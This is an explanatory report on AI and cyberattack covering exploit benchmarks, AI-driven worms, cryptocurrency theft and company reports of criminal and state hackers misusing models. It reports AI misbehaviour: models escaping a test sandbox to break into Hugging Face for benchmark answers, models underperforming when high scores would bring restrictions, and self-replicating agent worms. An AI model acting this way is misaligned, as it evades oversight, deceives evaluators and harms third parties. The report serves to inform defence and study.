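# AI systems and cyberattack: criminal use, self-copying across networks, and theft of cryptocurrency

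## What is the concern about AI and hacking?

Hacking means using a weakness in a computer system to gain access, data or control that the system's owner has not allowed. It has long required skill that few people have. This gave some protection, because an expert attacker has limited time and uses it where the reward is large. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of this work. They read program code, find mistakes in it and write code that exploits them. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that it had not explicitly trained its model Mythos Preview to do this, and that the ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The same gains made the model better at repairing software, which suggests that a developer cannot easily keep one skill and drop the other.

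The concern is that a person will use an AI system to attack somebody (misuse), or that an AI system will attack although nobody wanted it to, because it pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend (misalignment). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, makes a similar distinction. It lists cyberattacks under malicious use, and lists loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, under malfunctions. An unwanted attack can be far less serious than loss of control. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 its own models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

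The cases sometimes overlap. Someone might instruct a system to escape human control, or release a self-spreading program and then lose control of it. The distinction still matters for defence, because closing a criminal's account does not stop a developer's model from misbehaving in the developer's own laboratory.

Three outcomes recur in both cases: ordinary computer crime such as extortion and data theft, self-replication (an AI agent putting a working copy of itself on another machine), and cryptocurrency theft. All three depend on getting into machines or accounts that belong to someone else. Each could also make the others easier. Stolen machines can supply the computing power that a copy needs, stolen money can rent more of it, and more copies can search more networks for things worth stealing. A criminal could profit from this cycle, and with a misaligned system it could leave copies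 running where the developer cannot switch them off. The full cycle requires every step to work, and the evidence for some steps is much better than for others. Bengio and colleagues list self-replication as only one of several capabilities that loss of control might require, along with long-range planning and evading oversight, and they note that experts disagree on the combination.

### The stages of an intrusion

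An intrusion usually takes several steps, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) groups into four stages in *Common cyber attacks* (2016). In the survey stage, the attacker collects information about the target, such as which software it runs, who works there and what it has left exposed. In the delivery stage, the attacker gets into a position to attack, for instance by reaching an online service or emailing an employee. In the breach stage, the attacker gains unauthorised access. In the last stage, which the NCSC calls "affect", the attacker carries out the goal of the attack, such as stealing files, redirecting a payment or shutting a system down. Before this, the attacker often moves from the first machine to others in the same network, which is called lateral movement.

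The breach depends on a vulnerability, a weakness in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The NCSC counts programmers' mistakes, useful features that attackers can abuse, and human error, such as a default password that nobody changed. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, an attacker also needs an exploit, a working way of using the weakness, and building one is a separate skill from finding the weakness. The most valuable vulnerabilities are zero-days, which the people who could fix them do not yet know about, so no patch exists. In 2016, according to the NCSC, they sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds. After a zero-day becomes public, attackers turn it into a reusable tool, sometimes within days.

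*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a widely used paper from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, divides the process more finely, into seven stages. It adds a stage before delivery, in which the attacker prepares the malicious program, and two after the breach, in which he installs a lasting foothold and sets up a channel for directing the machine. The paper calls the sequence a kill chain, because a defender who blocks any one stage stops the attack. Even a zero-day gains the attacker little if he then uses tools and servers that the defender already recognises.

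That last point rests on the argument by Hutchins and colleagues that attackers have to reuse their tools to keep intrusions economical. They also assumed that a human intruder would be at the keyboard once the channel was open. AI could undermine both assumptions. If a model can write new tools for every target at little cost, defenders will see fewer repeats, and nobody has to sit at the keyboard. An AI attacker must still get through each stage of the chain, and an obstacle that does not depend on recognising the attacker, such as a patch for the flaw being exploited, works against an AI as it would against a person.

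### Agents, harnesses and weights

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools such as a command line, along with memory and instructions. The model and harness together make an AI agent, which can work through many steps without a person approving each one. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) calls the harness a scaffold and describes it as a layer between the model and its surroundings that gathers incoming information into a form the model can use and turns the model's output into actions.

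The harness can greatly affect how well a model performs. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) used a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI calculation. Earlier researchers had dismissed such models as too weak to be a serious threat. Guan and colleagues suspect that the small models reasoned well enough but mostly lacked technical knowledge, and they found that a well-made harness could make up for much of what was missing. A poor test score may therefore be due as much to the harness as to the model.

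The weights are the stored numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and offer access over the internet, so they can watch accounts, refuse requests and cut customers off. These controls don't apply to an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall such a model after release, that users can strip out its safeguards by further training, and that attackers can run it offline. They also see benefits in open weights, which let researchers with little money study the models and let organisations keep sensitive data on their own machines.

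How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Bengio and colleagues put the lag at under a year on prominent benchmarks. If that holds, a company's safeguards keep a given skill from unsupervised users for about a year at most. Open weights also make full self-replication easier to imagine. An agent that runs on a closed model can copy its harness to another machine, but the copy still has to call the company's servers, where the company can block it. With open weights, the agent can copy the model too. Stolen weights would also allow this, though as of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft.

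### Worms before and after AI

Worms, programs that copy themselves across networks without a person directing each step, are much older than language models. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one of the first to spread over the internet. It affected computers running a version of the Unix operating system, and Morris became the first person convicted of a felony under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm hit more than 300,000 Windows computers in a few days, locked their files, demanded payment in Bitcoin and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. It contained no AI and relied on an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed. Microsoft had released a patch months earlier. The NotPetya worm used the same vulnerability later that year and caused over $10 billion of damage.

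Each of these worms carried a fixed set of methods that its author had chosen, so it could no longer spread once administrators had patched the flaws those methods relied on. An AI-driven worm would choose its method for each machine. Guan and colleagues built a prototype that examines a target, works out an approach and tries another if the first one fails. In their isolated 33-machine network, it copied itself to about 20 machines on average. The prototype could also use newly published security warnings, including some that appeared after its model's training had ended.

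Attackers used to have to choose between tailoring an attack to one victim, which was expensive, and using the same crude attack on thousands of machines, which worked only on those with a particular vulnerability. Guan and colleagues argue that AI removes this choice. It also removes much of the cost, because their worm ran its model on the GPUs of machines it had already taken over, so each further infection cost the attacker nothing. Only four months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had judged models too large and demanding to embed in malicious software. The prototype avoided this problem by installing the model only on machines with a suitable processor and having its copies on other machines use the model remotely.

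The team filled the network with known weaknesses and chose not to make the worm stealthy. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the experiment from outside, treats it as better evidence that the worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly. It also notes that patching, dividing networks into separate zones and cancelling stolen passwords still block the worm's routes. Closing one hole could stop WannaCry everywhere but will not stop a worm like this one, though the worm still cannot enter a machine on which every hole is closed.

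### Wallets, private keys and smart contracts

A cryptocurrency is digital money with no bank in charge. Thousands of computers keep a shared record of who owns what, called a blockchain, and agree on each addition to it. A wallet is a program or device that stores private keys, the secret numbers that authorise payments, rather than the coins themselves. When an owner pays someone, the wallet uses the key to sign the instruction, and the network checks the signature but not the identity of the person using the key. A thief who has copied the key can therefore spend the money as the owner could.

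A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money by fixed rules, for instance to run a lending service or a currency exchange. A thief may not need a key to steal from one, because if the rules contain a mistake, the program will pay out to anyone who triggers the mistake. The code is often public, so thieves can search it for mistakes.

A bank can freeze an account or recall a transfer, and a court can order it to. On a blockchain, no single party has that power over a completed payment. Undoing one requires persuading most of the people who run the network's computers to change the shared record or its rules. In 2016, most of the Ethereum network accepted a rule change that returned money taken from a smart contract called The DAO, but such rescues are very rare. Victims can more realistically hope that the money passes through an exchange or takes the form of a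 coin whose issuer can freeze it.

These features help any thief, and they matter especially for misaligned systems. Bengio and colleagues mention, as one obstacle to self-replication, that models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computing. Using a private key requires no identity check, but spending the money on computing power is harder because many providers ask who is paying.

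### Ability, tendency and the evidence for each

A system's capability is what it can do if it tries, and its propensity is what it tends to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that knows how to teach someone to make a biological weapon but refrains from doing so. Capability matters most for misuse, because the criminal supplies the aim. A model's tendency to refuse helps only as long as the criminal cannot persuade it to comply or train the refusals away. Harm from misalignment requires both capability and propensity. Bengio and colleagues add that it also requires opportunity, which includes the access and permissions people have given the system. A model that could break into a bank's systems but doesn't tend to try is therefore dangerous mainly when someone misuses it.

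Researchers have so far measured capability far more than propensity, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) observes. Its experiments found that systems of similar ability can differ in their tendencies, which predictably affects what they do. Propensity is also harder to measure. Researchers can ask a model whether it would secretly copy itself to avoid being replaced, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that the answer reveals much about an agent that finds news of its replacement among hundreds of office messages and has the tools to act on it. They concede that the evidence for their doubt is preliminary.

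Most evidence about AI and hacking comes from controlled tests, AI companies' records and incident reports. A controlled test can show that a system can do something under known conditions, and other researchers can repeat the test. However, success in a test doesn't establish what would happen against a defended network. A failed test is even less conclusive, because the system might have succeeded with a better harness, and because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower after learning that a high score would bring restrictions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore states that current tests cannot rule out a harmful capability.

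Company records show what people actually ask a model to do, which laboratory tests cannot. They are good evidence that criminals use a given model, and of the tasks they use it for. But a company can see only activity on its own service, so it may never learn whether an attack worked, and it cannot observe an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

Incident reports can document the damage from break-ins that happened, but they leave out attacks that victims missed or kept quiet. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous year, and the survey warns that the true figure may be higher for this reason. The traces on a victim's machine also don't always show whether an AI system was involved. The hardest thing to establish is uplift, meaning what AI added to the attacker's results beyond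 what he could have done without it. Bengio and colleagues caution that an apparent rise in attacks may be caused by AI or by defenders getting better at noticing them.

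## How well can AI systems break into computers?

Researchers measure AI models' hacking skill with tasks that a computer can grade. These range from small puzzles to simulated company networks. A model that does well on one kind of task may fail on another, so a score means little unless we know which tasks it covers.

### From puzzles to working exploits

Capture-the-flag tasks come from human hacking contests. The organisers hide a piece of data, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness, and the contestant succeeds by retrieving it. Cybench, published in 2024, contains 40 such tasks. They are easy to mark because the agent either retrieves the flag or doesn't. However, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tasks use artificial vulnerabilities in fairly small programs. They are also now too easy for the best models. OpenAI has dropped its own capture-the-flag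 test because recent models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

*CyberGym* (2025) instead tests agents on 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 real software projects. The agent gets a description of a flaw and the unpatched code, and succeeds if it produces an input that triggers the flaw. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that turning such an input into an exploit is a further step and may be impossible.

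Two benchmarks from spring 2026 test that further step. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built ExploitBench from 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs in web pages. It divides building an exploit into 16 capabilities and gives a model partial credit for achieving some of them. They range from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice, which in a browser is like taking control of a whole tab.

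ExploitGym, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, gives no partial credit. Its 898 tasks cover ordinary programs (520), V8 (185) and the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system (193). The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must then retrieve a flag that it can reach only by running unauthorized code. A second AI system reads the record of the attempt and rejects the attempt if the agent used a different, perhaps easier, vulnerability. Of the two AI systems used as judges, one agreed with human experts on all 58 attempts that the experts had also judged, and the other agreed on 56.

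On ExploitGym in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, solved 157 tasks within the two-hour limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54, while none of the other four models solved more than 15. The differences were sharpest on the kernel tasks, where GPT-5.5 solved 22, Mythos Preview solved 12 and no other model solved more than one. Wang and colleagues consider success on these tasks an especially strong sign of skill, because attackers must predict a memory layout that other programs keep disturbing and often depend on timing they cannot fully control. On ExploitBench, Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview ran its own code on 21 of the 41 targets, while no other model did so on any target with the standard harness.

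AI systems can improve at finding vulnerabilities and at exploiting them at different rates. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and found progress in identifying vulnerabilities, but the model was still far behind Mythos 5, which has more specialised access, at exploiting them.

### Scores in autumn 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for the public, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has looser safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates them as the company's strongest models on cyber tasks so far. The figures below come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

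| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% |

In May, the best ExploitGym result was 157 out of 898 tasks, or 17%. Part of the rise since then is due to changed test conditions: OpenAI used a revised set of 869 tasks and set no time limit for its own models. OpenAI tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way, so their results are easier to compare. Astra solved more tasks with less computation.

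Both benchmarks give the agent a known flaw. Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, runs a suite called FrontierCyber in which the agent attacks current software and devices with no planted weaknesses. The agent succeeds if it reaches a stated goal, such as running commands on a server. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system, in a browser's JavaScript engine and on an up-to-date mobile device. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its protections in place.

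OpenAI's own experts got a more alarming result when they gave Astra the source code of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and told it to break in. They could step in only for safety and to check its work. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Breaking into the operating system took less than 12 hours. Partly because of these results, OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. That level requires a model to be able to produce either zero-day exploits against many hardened critical systems without human help, or new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets when given only a stated goal.

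These results are hard to reconcile fully because neither company names the hardened systems it used. Effort may explain some of the difference, since OpenAI let Astra direct up to 64 subordinate agents for more than a day. An attacker willing to pay for that on one valuable target may get further than a test spread over 226 targets. Irregular's result is therefore better evidence about typical targets, while OpenAI's better shows what the model can do at maximum effort.

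### Simulated networks and long tasks

An exploit gets an attacker into one machine. To test the rest of an intrusion, evaluators build cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must move from machine to machine. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has a range called The Last Ones that imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI records how many steps the agent completes and counts an attempt as a full success only if it completes them all. A second range, Cooling Tower, tests a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

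AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones 3 times in 10. In a later comparison on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which also tests long, multi-stage attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for Astra.

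AISI measures the trend with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. AISI uses a set of narrower hacking tasks, and sets each task's length by timing human experts or estimating how long they would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above even the faster trend. AISI could not measure by how much, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt.

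METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures software work in general in a similar way. AISI calculates from METR's results a doubling time of about 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own figure for hacking. Software work is a broader skill than hacking, but a long intrusion, like a long software task, requires an agent that can keep working towards a goal for hours.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

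The strongest models in these tests are closed, and their developers' controls protect people only until an open-weight model reaches the same skill. On 16 October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as high on cyber tasks as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight models*). The scores combine results from several cyber benchmarks on a single scale.

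AISI had used a more direct method in July. It tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, on 70 narrow tasks and on its ranges, then compared its release date with those of closed models that performed about equally well. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on the narrow tasks, and Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, on The Last Ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6.

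All of these estimates average over skills on which the lag differs. By Z.ai's own figures, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger flaws, ahead of both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It came behind both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws, so the CyberGym result alone would give the false impression that the lag had disappeared altogether.

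A steady lag is also weak evidence of how soon open-weight models will match a sudden jump. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest advances AISI had seen. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight developers will match those advances as quickly.

Browser makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned such fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits required at most one click from the victim.

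### Why the scores may overstate the danger

No security team defends the networks in AISI's ranges. The agent starts with a foothold inside and loses nothing by setting off an alarm. In a well-run company, an agent that spent hours trying one attack after another would risk being thrown out long before step 32. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges, includes some defences on individual machines, and leading systems got past some of them, but this is still easier than facing people who respond. Irregular tests the ability to avoid detection separately. Astra scored 52% on this, against 51% for its predecessor, although it had become much better at almost everything else. I find this one of the more useful recent results because it suggests that systems can get better at breaking in without getting better at staying hidden.

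The exploit benchmarks also leave out protections built into modern systems that make a flaw harder to use, for example by shuffling where a program keeps its data in memory. Wang and colleagues switched these protections off for their main results. When they switched them back on and repeated the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's fell from 120 to 21.

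A model may also have read about known flaws in training. OpenAI suspects that this inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability, recalled a different published one, and broke in with that. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39% on this version.

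Memory probably does not account for the whole drop. The new test includes official Chrome releases as targets, and some of the software flaws it uses may not allow a full exploit. Astra also found two zero-days during the test, which it cannot have remembered from published reports. There is similar evidence that Mythos Preview does not rely only on memory. On one ExploitBench task, it built an unusually reliable exploit using a method that Lee, the benchmark's co-author, had discussed privately with another expert and dismissed as too complicated. Lee knew of no public description of the method.

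A model can also find the answers during a test. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were looking for solutions to ExploitGym (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). The revised benchmark keeps the agent offline throughout the test.

The large budgets used in these tests are a fairly weak reason to doubt the results, because they would not deter a serious attacker. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) for each attempt at a range, which cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 used about $35 of computation per task, or roughly $260 per working exploit once failures are included. Those exploits were for known flaws with protections turned off, and a new attack on a hardened browser would cost far more. But buyers have long paid far more than $260 for a zero-day.

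Safeguards matter more, because nearly all the scores above describe models whose developers had switched off the filters that normally block harmful requests. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 solved nothing on ExploitGym. The filters stopped 88% of attempts before the agent had taken any action, and in the rest it got no further than looking around. Wang and colleagues used their ordinary instructions and did not disguise the purpose, so the result shows what happens when a criminal asks openly. The unfiltered scores are relevant to a criminal who gets past the filters, to stolen weights, and to a misaligned model inside a laboratory that has turned the filters off. Open-weight models may have few safeguards to switch off, since AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of them.

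### Why the scores may understate it

Some tasks have no solution. Wang and colleagues had no proof that each of their 898 flaws could lead to a full exploit, and the models together solved 239 across all runs, including some of six hours. Mythos Preview solved 157, which is 17% of the full set but about 66% of those 239. More than 239 can be solved, though, since Astra's 42.4% in September amounts to about 368 tasks. OpenAI also tested Astra on the hardest tasks in the set, some of them perhaps impossible, for *Path to Astra* (2026), and it solved 1.3% of these without cheating, according to R&D World.

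ExploitGym's strict marking also leaves out some successful break-ins. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but 69 did not count because it had used a vulnerability other than the assigned one. For the same reason, 90 of GPT-5.5's 210 flags did not count. The rule makes sense for comparing models on the same problem, but a real attacker can use any vulnerability that works. In some of these cases, the agent had searched the software for a new flaw after concluding that the assigned one was useless.

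Time limits and harnesses can hold a model back too. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit from two hours to six, Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first half hour, but Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on OpenAI's fresh test under a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. In ExploitBench's May 2026 results, only one model besides Mythos Preview ran its own code, on two targets and only with a private harness. Some models also failed because they refused the task or gave up early, judging the flaw impossible to exploit. Opus 4.7 did this so often that it solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6.

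AISI knowingly accepts a similar error so that it can compare models over the years. It uses a simple harness and caps each of its narrow tasks at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. Results can also differ between versions of a model that share a name. Mythos Preview did not solve Cooling Tower in AISI's first tests, but a later version with the same name did.

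## What do criminals and state hackers use AI for?

In 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each published accounts of how attackers use their models. Their records cover far more attackers than any single incident report but omit many, which affects almost every figure below.

### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studies 832 accounts that Anthropic banned from Claude for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated filters and its investigators. It banned other accounts for hacking in the same period, but the study includes only accounts whose activity was known in enough detail to classify.

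The team summarized what each account's user had done and matched the hacking methods in the summary to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue groups several hundred methods, called techniques, under 14 aims, called tactics, such as gaining first access or avoiding detection. The team recorded 13,873 actions, which covered 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. A recorded action means that the user worked on a method with Claude's help, not that the method succeeded. That help could be anything from writing a piece of code to running commands on a victim's machine.

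| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing malware (malicious software) | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising code or files | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening a target's defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Most of this use is preparation for attacks. Users asked for malicious programs that were hard to detect, and far fewer asked for help with lateral movement, which made up only 0.7% of all recorded actions. It is a little surprising that they mostly made tools, because 80% of them worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands as well as write them.

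The study does not establish why. The models available during the study period may have been poor at live intrusion, since Mythos Preview, which completed AISI's simulated network attack, came out only afterward. Attackers may already have had tools they trusted more for the later stages. Anthropic may also have banned many accounts before their owners reached those stages, which would lower the figure.

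Over the year, users shifted slightly toward activities that an attacker normally carries out after breaking in. Between the first and second six months, Guru and colleagues found 8.9% more cases of users looking for the accounts on a machine or network and 6.2% more cases of automated data theft. Cases of tool-building fell by 12% and phishing (tricking people with fake messages) by 8.6%. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, so users' requests changed without becoming more varied.

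### What the risk score adds up

Guru and colleagues gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100 and sorted the scores into low, medium, high and critical. The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second.

The score is the sum of three ratings: the threat posed by the user, including intent and technical skill; how much the model contributed to the harm the user asked for; and the observed or possible impact. Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact instead. Multiplication suits a forecast because an attack that lacks any essential element will fail, and a zero for any factor likewise makes the product zero.

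Guru and colleagues chose to add the scores rather than multiply them because they wanted to know which users deserve attention. Suppose someone has used Claude to build working malware, but investigators have found no victim and enter zero for impact. Multiplication would give a risk of zero, while addition keeps the points for intent and for the model's help, so the account still stands out. So does the account of a beginner who accidentally produces a dangerous exploit while experimenting with a coding agent, because the model has provided a dangerous capability even though the user had no malicious intent.

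Because of this choice, the score cannot predict whether an attack will succeed. An attacker with a high score may still lack something the attack needs to succeed, and an attacker who scores 60 is not necessarily twice as likely to succeed as one who scores 30. The rise from 33.5% to 56.1% therefore means that a larger share of the accounts in the sample looked worrying by Anthropic's measure, not that more of their attacks succeeded or that total damage rose.

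Guru and colleagues also used the score to study what distinguishes the most worrying users. Technical skill was a weak guide. The team removed skill from the score to avoid comparing it with itself, and found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The number of techniques a user tried was about as weak a guide, at 0.27. Lateral movement was the best marker. The 54 accounts that used AI for it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

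The finding about skill supports the worry that AI lets less able attackers do more, although it is based on how worrying users looked, not on what they achieved. The finding about lateral movement is harder to interpret because Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as one of the most heavily weighted activities in their risk score, and they compared accounts on the full score. If getting help with lateral movement itself raises an account's score, the scoring method produced some of the difference between accounts.

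Counting techniques also misses how an attacker combines them. GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the group behind an espionage campaign it disrupted in 2025, scored the maximum of 100 with only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts used. Guru and colleagues attribute the higher score to the group's harness, which let Claude carry out one stage after another by itself. ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of automation, so an analyst using only that catalogue would have considered the group fairly ordinary.

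### Which groups use AI, and at which stages

Anthropic removed identifying details from its data, so the study does not break its figures down by country or group. Google does name groups in its reports. It can combine what it sees on its model, Gemini, with its tracking of known hackers and with investigations of break-ins by Mandiant, its incident-response business, so it can sometimes connect a request to a later attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes an unidentified group that used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and login details. Soon afterwards, the group targeted all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

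The February report describes how government-backed hackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia used AI in the last three months of 2025. They did much of this work before any break-in. The Iranian group APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona likely to get a reply. It also used Gemini for translation. The North Korean group UNC2970, whose members pose as corporate recruiters, used Gemini to research security and defence companies, their technical jobs and salaries. Chinese groups did more technical work. APT31 pretended to be a security researcher and had Gemini analyse vulnerabilities and plan tests against specific American targets.

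Google Threat Intelligence Group had not yet seen any of these groups gain "breakthrough capabilities" from AI. Its evidence mostly shows people doing familiar work faster. The Chinese group UNC795 used Gemini several days a week for coding and research, but Gemini refused to help when the group tried to create tools that broke Google's rules.

By May 2026, Google was seeing hackers use AI more for work on vulnerabilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Google considers this amount of work impractical without AI. Chinese hackers used AI to look for flaws in routers and other small devices. Russia-linked hackers disguised malware aimed at Ukrainian organisations by padding it with harmless AI-written code, which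 in one program checked the computer's daylight-saving setting in 32 places. Criminals had a zero-day exploit that Google believes they developed with AI, though probably not with Gemini.

These were the notable cases, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers most commonly used AI for research and troubleshooting, as everyone else does. This fits the Anthropic study fairly well. Both companies saw a great deal of coding and preparation and relatively little use of AI inside a victim's network, at least until spring 2026.

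OpenAI's reports cover more kinds of abuse and include many cases that involve no hacking. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), includes two scams that very likely ran from Cambodia. In one, a fake dating agency drew in young Indonesian men with paid advertisements and a chatbot, and its staff then used ChatGPT to pressure them into ever larger payments. The staff also used ChatGPT for office work, such as translating between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. In the other, scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money that victims had lost to earlier scams. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert influence operation that used ChatGPT to write social media posts under invented identities and to help automate logins.

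OpenAI's hacking cases from October 2025 look more like those of Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a series of case studies, describes accounts linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups that tried to develop programs for controlling other people's computers and stealing passwords. OpenAI also banned Korean-language users who worked on malware and phishing and whose activity resembled a known campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions. A third group wrote phishing messages and scripts, and OpenAI thought its work matched the interests of Chinese intelligence.

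Scams deserve attention alongside exploits because a criminal does not need to break into a computer if he can persuade its owner to pay, and AI is good at writing persuasive messages in a language the criminal does not speak. But AI-written content wasn't enough by itself. OpenAI found that targeted advertisements did much to bring in victims for the dating scam, and that posts from a single AI-written batch could get tens of thousands of views or almost none, depending largely on who posted them.

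### More automation in autumn 2026

In September, Google reported that one criminal had used several AI agents to build and launch a large password-theft campaign in under six hours, according to CyberInsider. Most of the advantage still came from saving attackers time on tasks that had required repeated human research and coding, according to *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, The National CIO Review's summary of the report.

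In November, Google reported attackers finding and exploiting vulnerabilities with no human involved. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the main case, a system that turned newly published patches into attacks. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers, including criminals and suspected Chinese spies, were also using free agent tools made for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using one of these tools, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors.

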